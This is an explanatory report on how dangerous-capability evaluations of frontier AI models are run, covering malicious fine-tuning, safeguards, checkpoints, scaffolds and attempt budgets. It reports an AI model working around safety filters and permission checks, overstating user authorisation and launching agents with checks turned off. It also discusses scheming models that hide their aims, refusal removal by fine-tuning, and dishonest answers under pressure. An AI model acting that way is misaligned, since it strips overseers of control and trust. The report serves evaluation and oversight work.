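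Wallace and colleagues criticise earlier open releases for reporting how often the released model refused unsafe requests, since determined attackers would not use the model as released. They imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good training software, the ability to collect specialised data and a computing budget of perhaps several million dollars. This attacker could retrain gpt-oss extensively but could not build a model of that quality from scratch. To simulate this attacker, the researchers trained separate biology and cybersecurity versions with the methods OpenAI uses for its own reasoning models. They trained the cybersecurity version on 264 hacking puzzles and reserved the professional-level ones for the final test.

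The training greatly improved the model's performance in biology, partly because the model stopped refusing requests. The altered model was only slightly behind o3, and by some measures it was not behind at all. It beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and scored lower on the other three. On a further set of tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it did about as well as o3 on average. It still did worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols.

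Cybersecurity training raised scores on the professional puzzles only slightly, by no more than chance could explain, and every model scored zero on OpenAI's cyber ranges unless it received hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or giving up on a promising approach, which the model's original training was already meant to correct. The researchers estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75 percent of the professional set. The worst case depends on where the attacker uses the model, because an attacker searching published code for flaws could make that many attempts, but one trying to stay unnoticed on a live network probably could not.

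OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the altered models did not reach the company's "High" level in either area, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might achieve more than they did, because their training sets were small and their scaffolds simple. They also did not try adding back the biology texts that OpenAI had filtered out before the original training. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) agrees that worst-case assessment of open models has to include malicious fine-tuning, but says it is still unclear how to do this rigorously.

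The worst case also depends on how the developer built the model. The Singapore document cites research in which filtering biohazard texts out of the original training data made a model over ten times more resistant to later learning biohazard skills than adding safety training afterwards did. OpenAI took a milder step, roughly halving the material from several biology datasets, and found no clear effect on scores. Evaluators cannot assume, without testing, that a developer's filtering has lowered a model's worst-case capability.

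Wallace and colleagues also compared gpt-oss with other open models, to see how much its release would add to what attackers already had. On most of the biology tests, another open model scored at or near the level of the released gpt-oss. They warn against relying on this comparison alone, because successive releases could each add a little and together reach a dangerous level.

### One model, two products

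Anthropic's latest models show how the choice works for a closed model. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to a few organisations, then less than three months later publicly released Fable 5, a model of the same class with added safeguards, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). The current versions, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos, which has looser safeguards.

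Fable's safeguards can redirect requests as well as block them. If they flag a question about cybersecurity, most Claude applications send it to an older model, Opus 4.8, and questions flagged for biology go to Opus 5, according to Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2*. Developers who connect to the model directly have to set up this fallback themselves. With the fallback in place, a Fable customer uses a system of at least three models, and a harmful request may reach any of them.

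This affects how to read Anthropic's published scores. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific research tasks, Fable 5.2 scores 74.6 percent and Mythos 5.2 scores 75.3, so the safeguards hardly affect the result. On a test of rediscovering known software flaws, Anthropic reports 89.6 percent for Mythos and no separate score for Fable. The Mythos score is relevant to a security company with access to Mythos, or to an attacker who has completely defeated Fable's safeguards. It does not measure how much help an ordinary Fable customer would get, which depends on how often the safeguards trigger and how good Opus 4.8 is at the same task.

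The previous pair shows that the effect of safeguards is hard to predict. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, the software blogger paddo (2026) points out that Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work. Fable lost the points because its cybersecurity safeguards interfered with tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. paddo also notes that every successful attack in one set of Anthropic's tests ran on the fallback model. An evaluator who tested only the Fable weights would have missed them.

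Mythos 5.1 refused malicious coding requests about as often as other recent Claude models, although Mythos is sometimes treated as the model with no protections. Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 that way in one passage of its system card, but elsewhere in the card calls its safeguards "more permissive". The helpful-only version is separate from Mythos. An evaluator who wants to know the most a thief could get from the weights should therefore check whether refusals lowered the Mythos score.

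Users differ between the two products as well. For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic ran a biology exercise in which teams, including specialists in viruses that infect bacteria, worked on a research problem with the model's help. According to results quoted in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), 13 of the 16 participants said they could not have finished within the 16 hours allowed without the model, although no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. This is some evidence about what vetted experts can do with Mythos, but it depends on the participants' own guesses about how they would have done without the model. It is much weaker evidence about novices using Fable. The teams also ran into operational problems that Anthropic attributed partly to its products and tools rather than the model, so someone who stole the model and ran it with better software might avoid them.

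### Whether to count the safeguards

People who want tests to include the safeguards argue that safety is a property of the whole system. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* supports the general point, noting that a change in the deployment environment can change the risk even when a model's capabilities stay the same. A test without safeguards describes a system that hardly any customer can get, so a company that relied on such tests alone would hold back products that are reasonably safe. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training to make a known chemical or biological weapon. If Anthropic had based its decision on that finding alone, it would not have released Fable 5.1 to the public.

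The opposing argument is that safeguards fail, so developers must know what happens when they do. For example, someone found a way past Fable 5's safeguards, and the US government responded with export controls. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that a new filter blocks the technique in over 99 percent of cases. That figure is impressive for a known technique, but it gives little information about undiscovered ones. Bengio and colleagues add that attackers may be able to study open models to find weaknesses in similar closed ones.

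How much the two sides disagree depends on how many attempts the attacker makes. Suppose that a model without safeguards completes a harmful task in 40 percent of attempts, and that the safeguards stop 99 percent of attempts. Each attempt through the product then succeeds 0.4 percent of the time (0.01 × 0.4), so testing without safeguards overstates the success rate per attempt a hundredfold. But over 100 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.996¹⁰⁰, or about 33 percent. If the developer closes the account after five attempts, the chance falls to about 2 percent.

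Real attempts are not independent, which strengthens the case for measuring the ceiling. A person who finds a gap in a filter can use it again and tell others about it, and from then on the relevant figure is close to 40 percent. Closing accounts helps only if monitoring detects the attempts and the attacker cannot open new accounts. An average over all attempts hides the difference between the many users whom the safeguards stop and the few whom they do not.

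For a closed product, a developer needs test results both for the model without safeguards and for the complete product. If the model cannot do the dangerous thing even without safeguards, the developer has little need to measure how well they work. If it can, the first result shows how much the safeguards have to prevent, and only a test of the complete product can show whether they prevent it. Companies broadly follow this order. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes companies assessing what a model can do before they add safeguards. Some companies' frameworks then require a further assessment of the overall risk with the safeguards in place, while others only prescribe a set of safeguards. Without a test of the result, the claim about the product is unsupported.

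The argument for counting safeguards mostly fails for open-weight models, because the developer cannot stop anyone from removing the safeguards. Safety still depends on the whole system, but for these models that is a reason for more caution. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* recommends that developers of open models act at lower levels of capability than developers of closed ones, because nothing downstream will reliably contain the risk.

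### Before release

Tests of the product and its worst-case version usually happen near the end of development. Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming, argues in *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) that this may be too late to detect it. A scheming AI system covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend while hiding its intentions or abilities from them.

The argument assumes that a scheming model is competent enough to avoid visible misconduct while people supervise it effectively, and that its reasoning is too obscure for anyone to work out how it would act in other circumstances. Evaluators can catch the model by testing the final version unless both conditions hold. When both hold, an earlier checkpoint might still have shown the problem, before the model became good at hiding it or later training removed the visible signs.

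Apollo therefore wants outsiders to examine the training run as well. They could test intermediate checkpoints, inspect the training data, or review how the developer responded to warning signs. Those responses matter because a developer who sees alarming reasoning may train the model on examples of nicer-looking reasoning. Any single correction may be sensible, but after many rounds the developer may have taught the model to look well-behaved without changing what it is trying to do. Outsiders could not tell from the final checkpoint how many rounds there had been.

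Apollo is very uncertain whether scheming is easier to detect during training, and says nobody knows how to test for it properly because no one has yet seen it emerge in a real training run. Apollo also plans to carry out such assessments, so it has an interest in developers adopting them. But even a moderate chance that scheming is easier to detect during training would justify testing some checkpoints, which Apollo thinks developers could start doing now. Unlike tests of the final version, these tests can run alongside training without delaying the launch.

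Internal use creates a simpler timing problem. A company can use a model for its own code and research long before the public gets it, and a test at release cannot prevent harm that has already happened. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes a review process before internal deployment. Anthropic also judges that catastrophic harm from known kinds of misalignment, or from kinds that appear only in certain contexts, is more likely to come from use inside the company than from customers' use. Models do a considerable amount of work there. Mowshowitz cites a METR estimate that AI has sped up AI research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3.

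Anthropic's monitoring of internal use also caught Mythos 5.1 working around safety filters or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. In a few cases the model launched other agents with permission checks turned off. Such incidents made up fewer than 0.01 percent of the outputs monitored, though that could still mean nearly 100 per million. The model appeared to be trying to finish its assigned task rather than pursue a goal of its own. Some of these behaviours depend on the permissions and software around the model, so an evaluator who tested the bare weights would be unlikely to see them.

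A company that wants to rule out such harms has to test before staff first use a model, and test again when they switch to a new checkpoint or give it more access. Embedded evaluators, who have access similar to an employee's, could do some of this work. However, early tests can be less valid. The Frontier Model Forum warns that a benchmark may reveal little about a model that has not yet been fine-tuned, so no one should take a low score at that stage as reassurance about the finished model.

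Release testing remains the best way to assess the product customers will get. The final weights, filters, fallback models and system prompt exist together only near release, so faults in how they interact can't appear earlier. Release testing can also catch a misaligned model that hides its aims badly or reasons in a way people can follow. For an open model, it is the last chance to find a danger while the developer can still keep the weights private.

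## Testing an earlier or altered version

Developers seldom allow enough time between finishing a model and launching it to test it thoroughly. Expert probing and uplift studies can take several weeks, and post-training usually continues during that time. If a full round of tests takes four weeks and training stops one week before launch, the developer can postpone the launch by three weeks, shorten the tests to one week, or test a checkpoint that lacks the last three weeks of training.

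A month of careful testing on an older checkpoint may reveal more than a rushed week with the final model, depending largely on what training remains. The last small part of pre-training probably changes a model's abilities very little. The last part of post-training can matter more, because developers use it to improve how the model follows instructions and uses tools. An agent that does these things badly may fail a hacking test even if it has the knowledge to pass.

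### The o1 system card

OpenAI (2024) published a system card for o1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, on 5 December 2024. In tests on hacking puzzles, with 12 attempts allowed per puzzle, o1 solved 13 percent of both the university-level and the professional puzzles. o1-preview, which OpenAI had released three months earlier, had solved 25 and 16 percent respectively. OpenAI attributed the gap largely to o1-preview's better instruction following, and rated o1's cybersecurity risk "Low". It also wrote that the model in these tests was "near-final" and that figures for the production model might vary.

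Many readers missed that remark and wondered why the new model was worse than the old one. The analyst Dylan Patel guessed that OpenAI had compressed the weights too much or cut the model's thinking time. Roon, a pseudonymous poster who wrote about OpenAI as "we", answered that some of the tests had used an earlier checkpoint, which was worse at following instructions than the released model.

On 19 December OpenAI added a section to the card naming the two checkpoints it had tested. It had run the refusal tests on the version released on 5 December, and the dangerous-capability tests and outside red teaming (attempts by experts to provoke harmful behaviour) on a near-final version. OpenAI judged that the results from the near-final version still applied, because the base model was the same and the later training had made only incremental improvements, including better formatting and instruction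 following. According to a footnote, OpenAI had already released a third, further improved version of o1 to customers on 17 December, which the card did not cover.

In *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, Mowshowitz objected that OpenAI had tested a weaker model, labelled the results "o1" and relied on them to decide whether o1 was safe. Roon defended the tests as meant to certify that models are not dangerous, not to show off what they can do. But a weaker checkpoint is especially unsuitable for certifying safety, because its failure at a task is little evidence that a stronger version would also fail.

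OpenAI's reasoning is fairly convincing for biology, where a little extra training in formatting is unlikely to teach a model much about viruses. It is much less convincing for hacking, because OpenAI had blamed the low scores on poor instruction following and then improved it before release. The released model might have done noticeably better on the same puzzles.

The consequences were probably small. OpenAI's rules at the time allowed it to release any model rated "Medium" or below with its safeguards in place. Mowshowitz thought o1 might deserve "Medium" in more areas than OpenAI had acknowledged, but he would have been surprised by a "High" rating. OpenAI may well have been right to release the model, even though its evidence for the "Low" rating in cybersecurity was weak.

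The poor labelling also misled careful readers. Mowshowitz wrongly assumed that the refusal tests had used the older checkpoint and that METR had tested the final model. He had asked OpenAI which results applied to the released model but had received no substantive answer after two days.

OpenAI did better with its next reasoning model, in January 2025. The *o3-mini system card* named the near-final and launched checkpoints from the start. OpenAI used the near-final checkpoint only for red teaming and two persuasion tests with human participants, and ran everything else on the launched model. The exceptions all involved people, and such tests are slower and more expensive to repeat than automated ones.

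### The Financial Times report

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days to test new models. The newspaper cited eight people familiar with the matter, according to Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). GPT-4 had been tested for six months. One current tester called the change "reckless", as quoted in City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*.

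Two of the complaints summarised in The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* were about which versions of a model were tested. A former technical employee called it bad practice to test checkpoints that the company then continued to develop. The Financial Times also reported that OpenAI had run its most demanding misuse tests only on older, less capable models. These tests involve fine-tuning a model on specially prepared data. In its safety report on o3-mini, for example, OpenAI said that a fine-tuned GPT-4o could solve a particular biology task, but gave no such result for newer models.

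OpenAI replied that its checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models and that automation had made testing more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

The complaint about fine-tuning seems the more serious of the two. A late checkpoint of o3-mini shares its base model and most of its training with the product. GPT-4o is a different model that lacks the same training in reasoning, so its failure at a task after fine-tuning would be weak evidence about o3-mini. OpenAI could have backed up the words "nearly identical" by publishing scores for the checkpoint and the released model on the same tests. Faster automated testing makes such a comparison easier.

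### What developers have disclosed since

In its late 2025 index, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, noted that four of the eight companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese developer Z.ai) had run their final round of safety tests on the released version. It made no such note for the other four, although this does not prove that they tested something else. Using the released version is also not enough to make a test good. The Institute's entry on Z.ai's biological and chemical testing contained no information about what the tests were.

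xAI received this credit for Grok 4. For a cheaper and faster model it had done something different: according to xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), every evaluation used "a near-final release checkpoint". xAI concluded that Grok 4 Fast was less capable than Grok 4 in the areas of concern. How far the missing training could undermine that conclusion depends on the gap between the two models. On CyBench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, Grok 4 Fast solved 30 percent and Grok 4 solved 43 percent, so the final training would have had to make a large difference. On a set of multiple-choice questions about biology the scores were 85 and 87 percent, and a small improvement could have closed the gap.

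For a later model, xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports results from the final deployed checkpoint unless otherwise stated. But xAI gave outside evaluators an early version to test its refusals and look for deceptive behaviour. If their findings differ from xAI's, a reader can't tell whether the two groups judged the model differently or the model changed between tests.

Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 describes tests of several ordinary checkpoints, several helpful-only ones and the final release candidate. Some checkpoints did better in biology and others in cybersecurity or autonomous work. Most results in the card come from the final version, but many of the dangerous-capability results come from whichever checkpoint scored highest, to show the worst case.

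This practice makes it less likely that a reassuring result is due to an unlucky choice of checkpoint. It can also make the reported score too high for any single version, even if all the versions are equally good. Suppose that five checkpoints each have a true success rate of 20 percent and attempt 100 tasks. Their scores will vary by chance, and the highest will be about 25 percent on average. This error is on the cautious side when the score is used to judge danger. However, the highest score offers protection only if some tested checkpoint was at least as capable as the released model, so the final version has to be among those tested.

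Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September 2026, likewise reports results from final checkpoints by default. Anthropic also notes in each section which of the two products it tested. Outside evaluators may receive other versions, such as a helpful-only one.

OpenAI has also reported highest scores, but to promote a model. When it launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its announcement gave the best result at any effort setting, which controls how long the model works on a problem, according to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026). Reporting the maximum is cautious when testing for danger, but in an advertisement it makes the model look better. Two Stanford researchers told Fortune that the model's system card did not always explain properly how OpenAI had run the tests.

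### Changes after the test

Even a test of the final checkpoint may not describe what customers use, because the company that runs the model can alter it, commonly by compressing it. Developers often store each weight as a 16-bit number, so a model with 100 billion weights takes up 200 gigabytes. Rounding the weights to 4 bits reduces this to about 50 gigabytes and lets the model run on fewer chips, but a 4-bit number can take only 16 values.

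Each rounding error is tiny, but a model chooses its next token from a list of probabilities, and a slight shift can change the choice when two options are close. This may hardly matter for a short question, but in a hacking task that runs to millions of tokens, one different choice near the start can lead the agent to take a different approach. Compression usually reduces ability somewhat, so a test of the uncompressed weights is likely to overestimate what the compressed product can do, which is safer than underestimating it. Compression could also weaken the model's refusals, so a developer should measure refusal rates again on the compressed version.

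Once a developer publishes a model's weights, any hosting company can offer the model to customers. The host chooses how much to compress the model, which software to run it on, how random its output is and how long its answers can be. The host also has to format each conversation the way the model learned in training, and a formatting mistake can make a capable model look incompetent. An evaluator who tests an open model through a single host may therefore mistake a problem with the host's setup for a weakness in the model. To find out the most that someone could do with the weights, evaluators should download them and run the model themselves.

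Companies can also change a model's behaviour a great deal without changing its weights. xAI measured how often Grok 4 Fast gave dishonest answers under pressure on a set of 1,000 questions. With reasoning switched on, the rate was 47 percent. It fell to 21 percent after xAI added a few sentences to the system prompt asking for truthful answers, but the deployed prompt had not included those sentences. If a company added or removed such a passage after testing, its published figure could be wrong by a factor of two, and customers would have no obvious way to find out.

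Improving instruction following, as OpenAI did with o1, can also have side effects. xAI tested whether its models would cooperate with misuse in agent tasks when the system prompt encouraged it. Grok 4.1 cooperated in 20 percent of cases and Grok 4.20 in 32 percent. xAI attributed the increase to the newer model obeying system prompts more closely. The two Grok models probably differ much more than the two o1 checkpoints did, but the result is a reason not to assume that training for better instruction following leaves safety scores unchanged.

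Some changes are invisible to users by design. Claude Fable 5 launched on 9 June 2026 with a safeguard that made it less effective at helping to develop advanced AI models. According to a passage from the original system card quoted by a commenter on Hacker News, users would not be able to see this safeguard at work. An evaluator who tested the public product's skill at AI research could have recorded a low score with no sign that anything had interfered. By 11 June Anthropic had revised the card, and its changelog referred to the earlier safeguard as the "initial version", so two evaluators who tested "Claude Fable 5" a few days apart may have tested different systems.

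Speed settings add further versions of a model. Anthropic offers an optional fast mode for Fable 5.2 that produces text up to 2.5 times as fast. A provider can speed up a model by giving it more hardware, which need not affect the answers, or by using approximations, which might. Before applying results from the normal mode to a fast one, an evaluator needs to know which method the provider used or compare the outputs.

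### Checking which model a service runs

Someone who has the weights can confirm that they are the right ones by computing a checksum, a short code that changes if any part of the file does. A customer of an online service sees only the model's answers. Comparing single answers is not much use, because models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same model will answer the same question differently each time. But the probability of each answer stays the same if nothing has changed.

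A tester can check whether the service differs from a trusted reference copy by asking both the same short questions many times. Suppose the tester asks for a one-word name for a cat, and the reference copy's most common answer appears 70 percent of the time, but only 50 percent of the time from the service. With about 90 answers from each, the tester has an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Ninety one-word answers use very few tokens, whereas a single attempt at AISI's cyber range can use 100 million.

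Using many questions can reveal subtler changes, but it also produces false alarms. At the usual 5 percent significance level, about five questions in a hundred will show a difference by chance. To allow for this, the tester can add up the differences over all the questions, then shuffle the answers at random between the two sources and recalculate the total. If thousands of shuffles rarely produce a total as large as the original, the service is probably not running the reference model in the same way.

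Anyone with enough hardware can make a reference copy of an open model. For a closed model, an evaluator could save a large set of answers during the official test and ask the same questions again on launch day. Comparing the two sets of answers would reveal an unannounced update.

The method is better at detecting that a model has changed than at showing whether the change is dangerous. A harmless adjustment to the model's tone could trigger a detection. Questions about cat names will not reveal an added filter that reacts only to questions about biology, so some questions should come from the area of concern. A provider who recognised the questions could also hide a change by sending them to the original model and everything else to a cheaper one.

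### How many tasks a comparison needs

To find out whether a change affected a dangerous capability, evaluators have to run the relevant tasks on both versions, and this takes more tasks than many test sets contain. Suppose that the old version succeeds at 20 percent of tasks and the new one at 30 percent, and that each attempts 100 tasks. If the results are independent, the standard error of the difference (its typical variation due to chance) is

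√(0.20 × 0.80 / 100 + 0.30 × 0.70 / 100) ≈ 0.061

or 6.1 percentage points. The true rise of 10 points is about 1.6 standard errors. By the usual convention, evaluators report a difference only if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, so they would miss this one more than 60 percent of the time, although the new model is half as likely again to succeed. For an 80 percent chance of detecting it, each version needs about

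(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.30 × 0.70) / 0.10² ≈ 290 tasks.

CyBench is far smaller, with 40 puzzles. Grok 4 solved 43 percent of them, and xAI reports 53 percent for Grok 4.20. If each model attempted each puzzle once, that is a difference of four puzzles, or about 0.9 standard errors when the scores are treated as independent samples. Since CyBench can barely distinguish these two successive models, it is unlikely to distinguish two checkpoints of the same model.

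Evaluators can detect smaller differences by giving both versions the same tasks and comparing the results task by task. In the example with 100 tasks, suppose that both versions solve the same 18, the new version solves 12 that the old one fails, and the old version solves 2 that the new one fails. The scores are still 20 and 30 percent, but the rise is now about 2.8 standard errors. Pairing the results removes the variation that comes from some tasks being harder than others. It helps less if success on each task is mostly luck.

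Finding no difference between two versions also doesn't show that they are equivalent. If both scored exactly 20 percent on 100 independent tasks, the evaluators could rule out, with 95 percent confidence, only a rise of more than about 9 points. To show equivalence, they have to decide beforehand how large a rise would be acceptable and then collect enough data to exclude anything larger. If the limit is 5 points and the two versions are equally good, each must be tested on about 790 independent tasks for an 80 percent chance of excluding a larger rise.

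### When "nearly the same model" is a justified claim

A developer does not always need such precision, because the difference between the two versions only has to be small compared with their distance from the danger threshold. If the threshold is 50 percent and both versions score 20 percent, a possible rise of 9 points would still leave the score well below it. If the threshold is 25 percent, the same rise would cross it, so the data can't show whether the model is below the threshold. Calling two versions "nearly the same" therefore means little until the developer says how large a change would alter the decision.

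The developer also has to choose tests that would reveal the effects of its change. After training a model to follow instructions better, it should rerun the agent tasks, which depend heavily on that skill, before it repeats a biology quiz. After changing a filter, it should retest the complete product. If it is unclear what the change might affect, rerunning a broad sample of the original tests is safer than guessing which ones are relevant.

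When there is no time to rerun evaluations, a developer can rely on its record of past updates. For example, if the last twenty updates of the same kind had each moved the scores by less than 4 points, a safety margin of 10 points would be reasonable. Without such a record, calling an update "incremental" describes only how much work the developer did, and does not rule out a jump in scores like the one AISI saw between two checkpoints of Mythos Preview.

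The claim also covers only the versions that the developer compared. Even if OpenAI had rerun every hacking puzzle on the o1 it released on 5 December, it would have needed another argument that the results applied to the version that replaced it twelve days later.

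## Tools, scaffolding and computing budget

Two tests of the same checkpoint can give different scores, because a score also depends on the software around the model. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent on ARC-AGI-3 in a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, but only 70.3 percent in the standard setup. *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes these figures from ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games in which the player must work out the rules and the goal without instructions. It doesn't test for anything dangerous, but the comparison isolates the effect of the setup well.

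The two setups differ mainly in what the model retains. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes them for the previous model, GPT-6 Astra, which scored 62.7 percent in the standard setup and 99.9 percent in the adapted one. In the standard setup, the model keeps only the notes it writes down. In the adapted setup, it also keeps its earlier reasoning, and when the conversation gets long, the software replaces the older parts with a summary (called compaction).

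OpenAI had investigated the problem in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official software discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. Once the record of play passed 175,000 characters, the software also deleted the oldest messages. OpenAI trains its models to work with retained reasoning and compaction, and uses both in ChatGPT. Enabling both raised the score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, while the model wrote about a sixth as much. OpenAI had an interest in the higher score, but ARC Prize's runs of GPT-6 Astra later showed an even larger gap.

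ARC Prize uses the standard setup to compare different companies' models on equal terms, and the adapted one to measure what a model can do with the features its developer built for it. A safety claim about a deployed product needs the second kind of result. Comparing a score from one setup with a score from the other is misleading. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that OpenAI declared the era of artificial general intelligence based on the 99.9 percent score. GPT-5.6 Sol's official score of 7.8 percent came from the standard setup, so it is fairer to compare it with GPT-6 Astra's 62.7 percent than with the 99.9 percent.

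### The elicitation gap

The elicitation gap is the difference between what evaluators get a model to do and the most that someone else could get from it. Evaluators cannot measure it directly, but they can see how much scores change when they improve their setup.

Tool formats are one source of the gap between evaluated and deployed systems. To use a tool, an agent writes a command in an exact format, and the scaffold carries it out. Developers train their models on particular formats. If the scaffold for a hacking task expects a different one, the model may put a file name in the wrong place, receive an error message and use much of its budget trying to correct the command. The attempt then counts as a failure at the hacking task, although the model never started the hacking itself.

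In 2024, METR tested o1 in a scaffold it had tailored to the model, and o1 performed about as well as humans who had two hours per attempt. METR estimated that around 70 percent of the failures it observed were probably spurious, including failures to use the supplied tools correctly. It did not know which tool formats OpenAI had used in training. Its first efforts to tailor the scaffold had already improved performance significantly, and METR did not consider its result a good upper bound. OpenAI likewise described its own dangerous-capability tests of o1 as a lower bound. Mowshowitz objected that deciding whether a model is safe requires an upper bound.

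Tools can also let a model work in a different way. When ARC Prize gave GPT-6 Astra a place to run code, the model wrote its own programs for each game. For a maze with guards, it first wrote a program to find routes, then added one for combat and one to predict where the patrols would move. A test without code execution would not have revealed this ability, and an attacker with an ordinary computer could easily let the model run code.

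Developers can also let a model reason for longer before it acts, usually through an effort setting. The benefit depends on the rest of the setup, as ARC Prize's results for GPT-6 Astra show:

| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

In the standard setup, raising reasoning effort from low to maximum more than tripled the score, though low effort did worse than none. In the adapted setup, the same increase made almost no difference, perhaps because a model that keeps its earlier conclusions has less to work out again. An evaluator who used the standard setup and tuned only the effort setting would have reached at most 62.7 percent and might have taken that for the model's limit.

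### Repeated attempts

An attacker who can try again does not need a reliable model. Suppose that the model succeeds at a task with probability p in one attempt, and therefore fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, the probability that all k of them fail is (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that succeeds on 2 percent of attempts has about an 87 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰). An evaluator who gives the same model ten attempts will see only failures about 82 percent of the time. Ten failures in a row rule out, with 95 percent confidence, only success rates above about 26 percent, because a model with that rate would fail all ten attempts about 5 percent of the time (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05).

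The formula gives the wrong answer when applied to an average over tasks of different difficulty. Suppose the model has a 4 percent chance on half the tasks and no chance on the rest. Its average is still 2 percent, but 100 attempts per task will solve only about 49 percent of the tasks. If it always solves two tasks in a hundred and never solves the others, more attempts add nothing. All attempts use the same weights, so a gap in the model's knowledge will affect every attempt.

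*Interaction Scaling* (2026) describes experiments with Claude Sonnet 4 on 15 hard coding tasks in which the formula fails in this way. With 1,000 tokens per task, sampling separate answers and counting the best one solved 80 percent of the tasks. Five times the budget allows about five times as many answers, which by the formula should have raised the rate to almost 100 percent (1 − 0.2⁵), but it stayed at about 78 percent, within the noise of the first result. When the model worked in a loop with feedback on its earlier attempts, its score rose from 58 to 93 percent over the same range, and loops of this kind reached at least 97.8 percent at 20,000 tokens. Fifteen tasks is a small sample, but the difference between the two curves is large. The loop did worse than separate answers at the smallest budget, so an evaluator who compared the methods only there would have chosen the one that is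 weaker at larger budgets.

Attempts can also affect each other outside the model. A failed attack on a live network may alert the defenders and make the next attempt harder, or it may reveal the target's password policy or software version and make the next attempt easier. The formula can therefore err in either direction, and evaluators need to know whether the attacker they have in mind can start each attempt from a clean state.

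The attacker must also be able to recognise a success. This is easy in a capture-the-flag puzzle, because finding the hidden text proves that the attack worked. But suppose a novice asks for 100 versions of a laboratory protocol and two of them would work. The formula correctly gives a high chance that at least one version works, but a novice who picks one at random has only a 2 percent chance of choosing one that does. Trying them all in a laboratory could take years.

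An imperfect checker helps a good deal. Suppose another model approves every working protocol and 5 percent of the faulty ones. Each attempt then has a 2 percent chance of producing a working protocol that passes and a 4.9 percent chance (0.98 × 0.05) of producing a faulty one that passes. The first protocol to pass will therefore work about 29 percent of the time, which is well above the novice's original 2 percent but well short of the 87 percent that the formula gives.

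McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, measured how much it helps models to know whether an answer is right. They let models submit answers repeatedly to 100 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. When models received feedback on whether each answer was correct, repeated submission raised the score by 25.2 percentage points. When they received only confirmation that the answer had been saved, the gain was 9.3 points. Even the smaller figure counts a question as solved if any submitted answer was right. Counting only the first or last answer lowered scores on most of the benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, where models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

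### Token budgets in cyber tests

Until late 2025, evaluators had good reason to stop an agent after a few million tokens. Many models lost track of what they had done or could not recover from an early mistake, so a larger budget rarely changed the result. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study with the security company Irregular, found that models released around November 2025 made productive use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. When AISI raised its limit from 10 to 50 million tokens, the models solved about 8 percent of its tasks for the first time.

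AISI found that the success rate rises roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling adds about the same number of percentage points. As an illustration, it describes a model that succeeds 5 percent of the time with 2 million tokens and 30 percent with 50 million. The gain is 25 points over about 4.6 doublings, or 5.4 points per doubling. If the developer's danger threshold were 20 percent, the model would cross it at around 14 million tokens, but a test that stopped at 2 million would show the model far below the threshold.

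Harder tasks take more tokens, which helps explain the shape of the curve. AISI's *More compute, more capability* compares the fewest tokens any agent needed for a task with the time a skilled human would take. Tasks that take a human ten times as long need roughly five to ten times as many tokens. A fixed token limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and these are often the ones that matter most for serious harm. No model finished The Last Ones, the 20-hour attack on a simulated company, on a budget of less than 30 million tokens.

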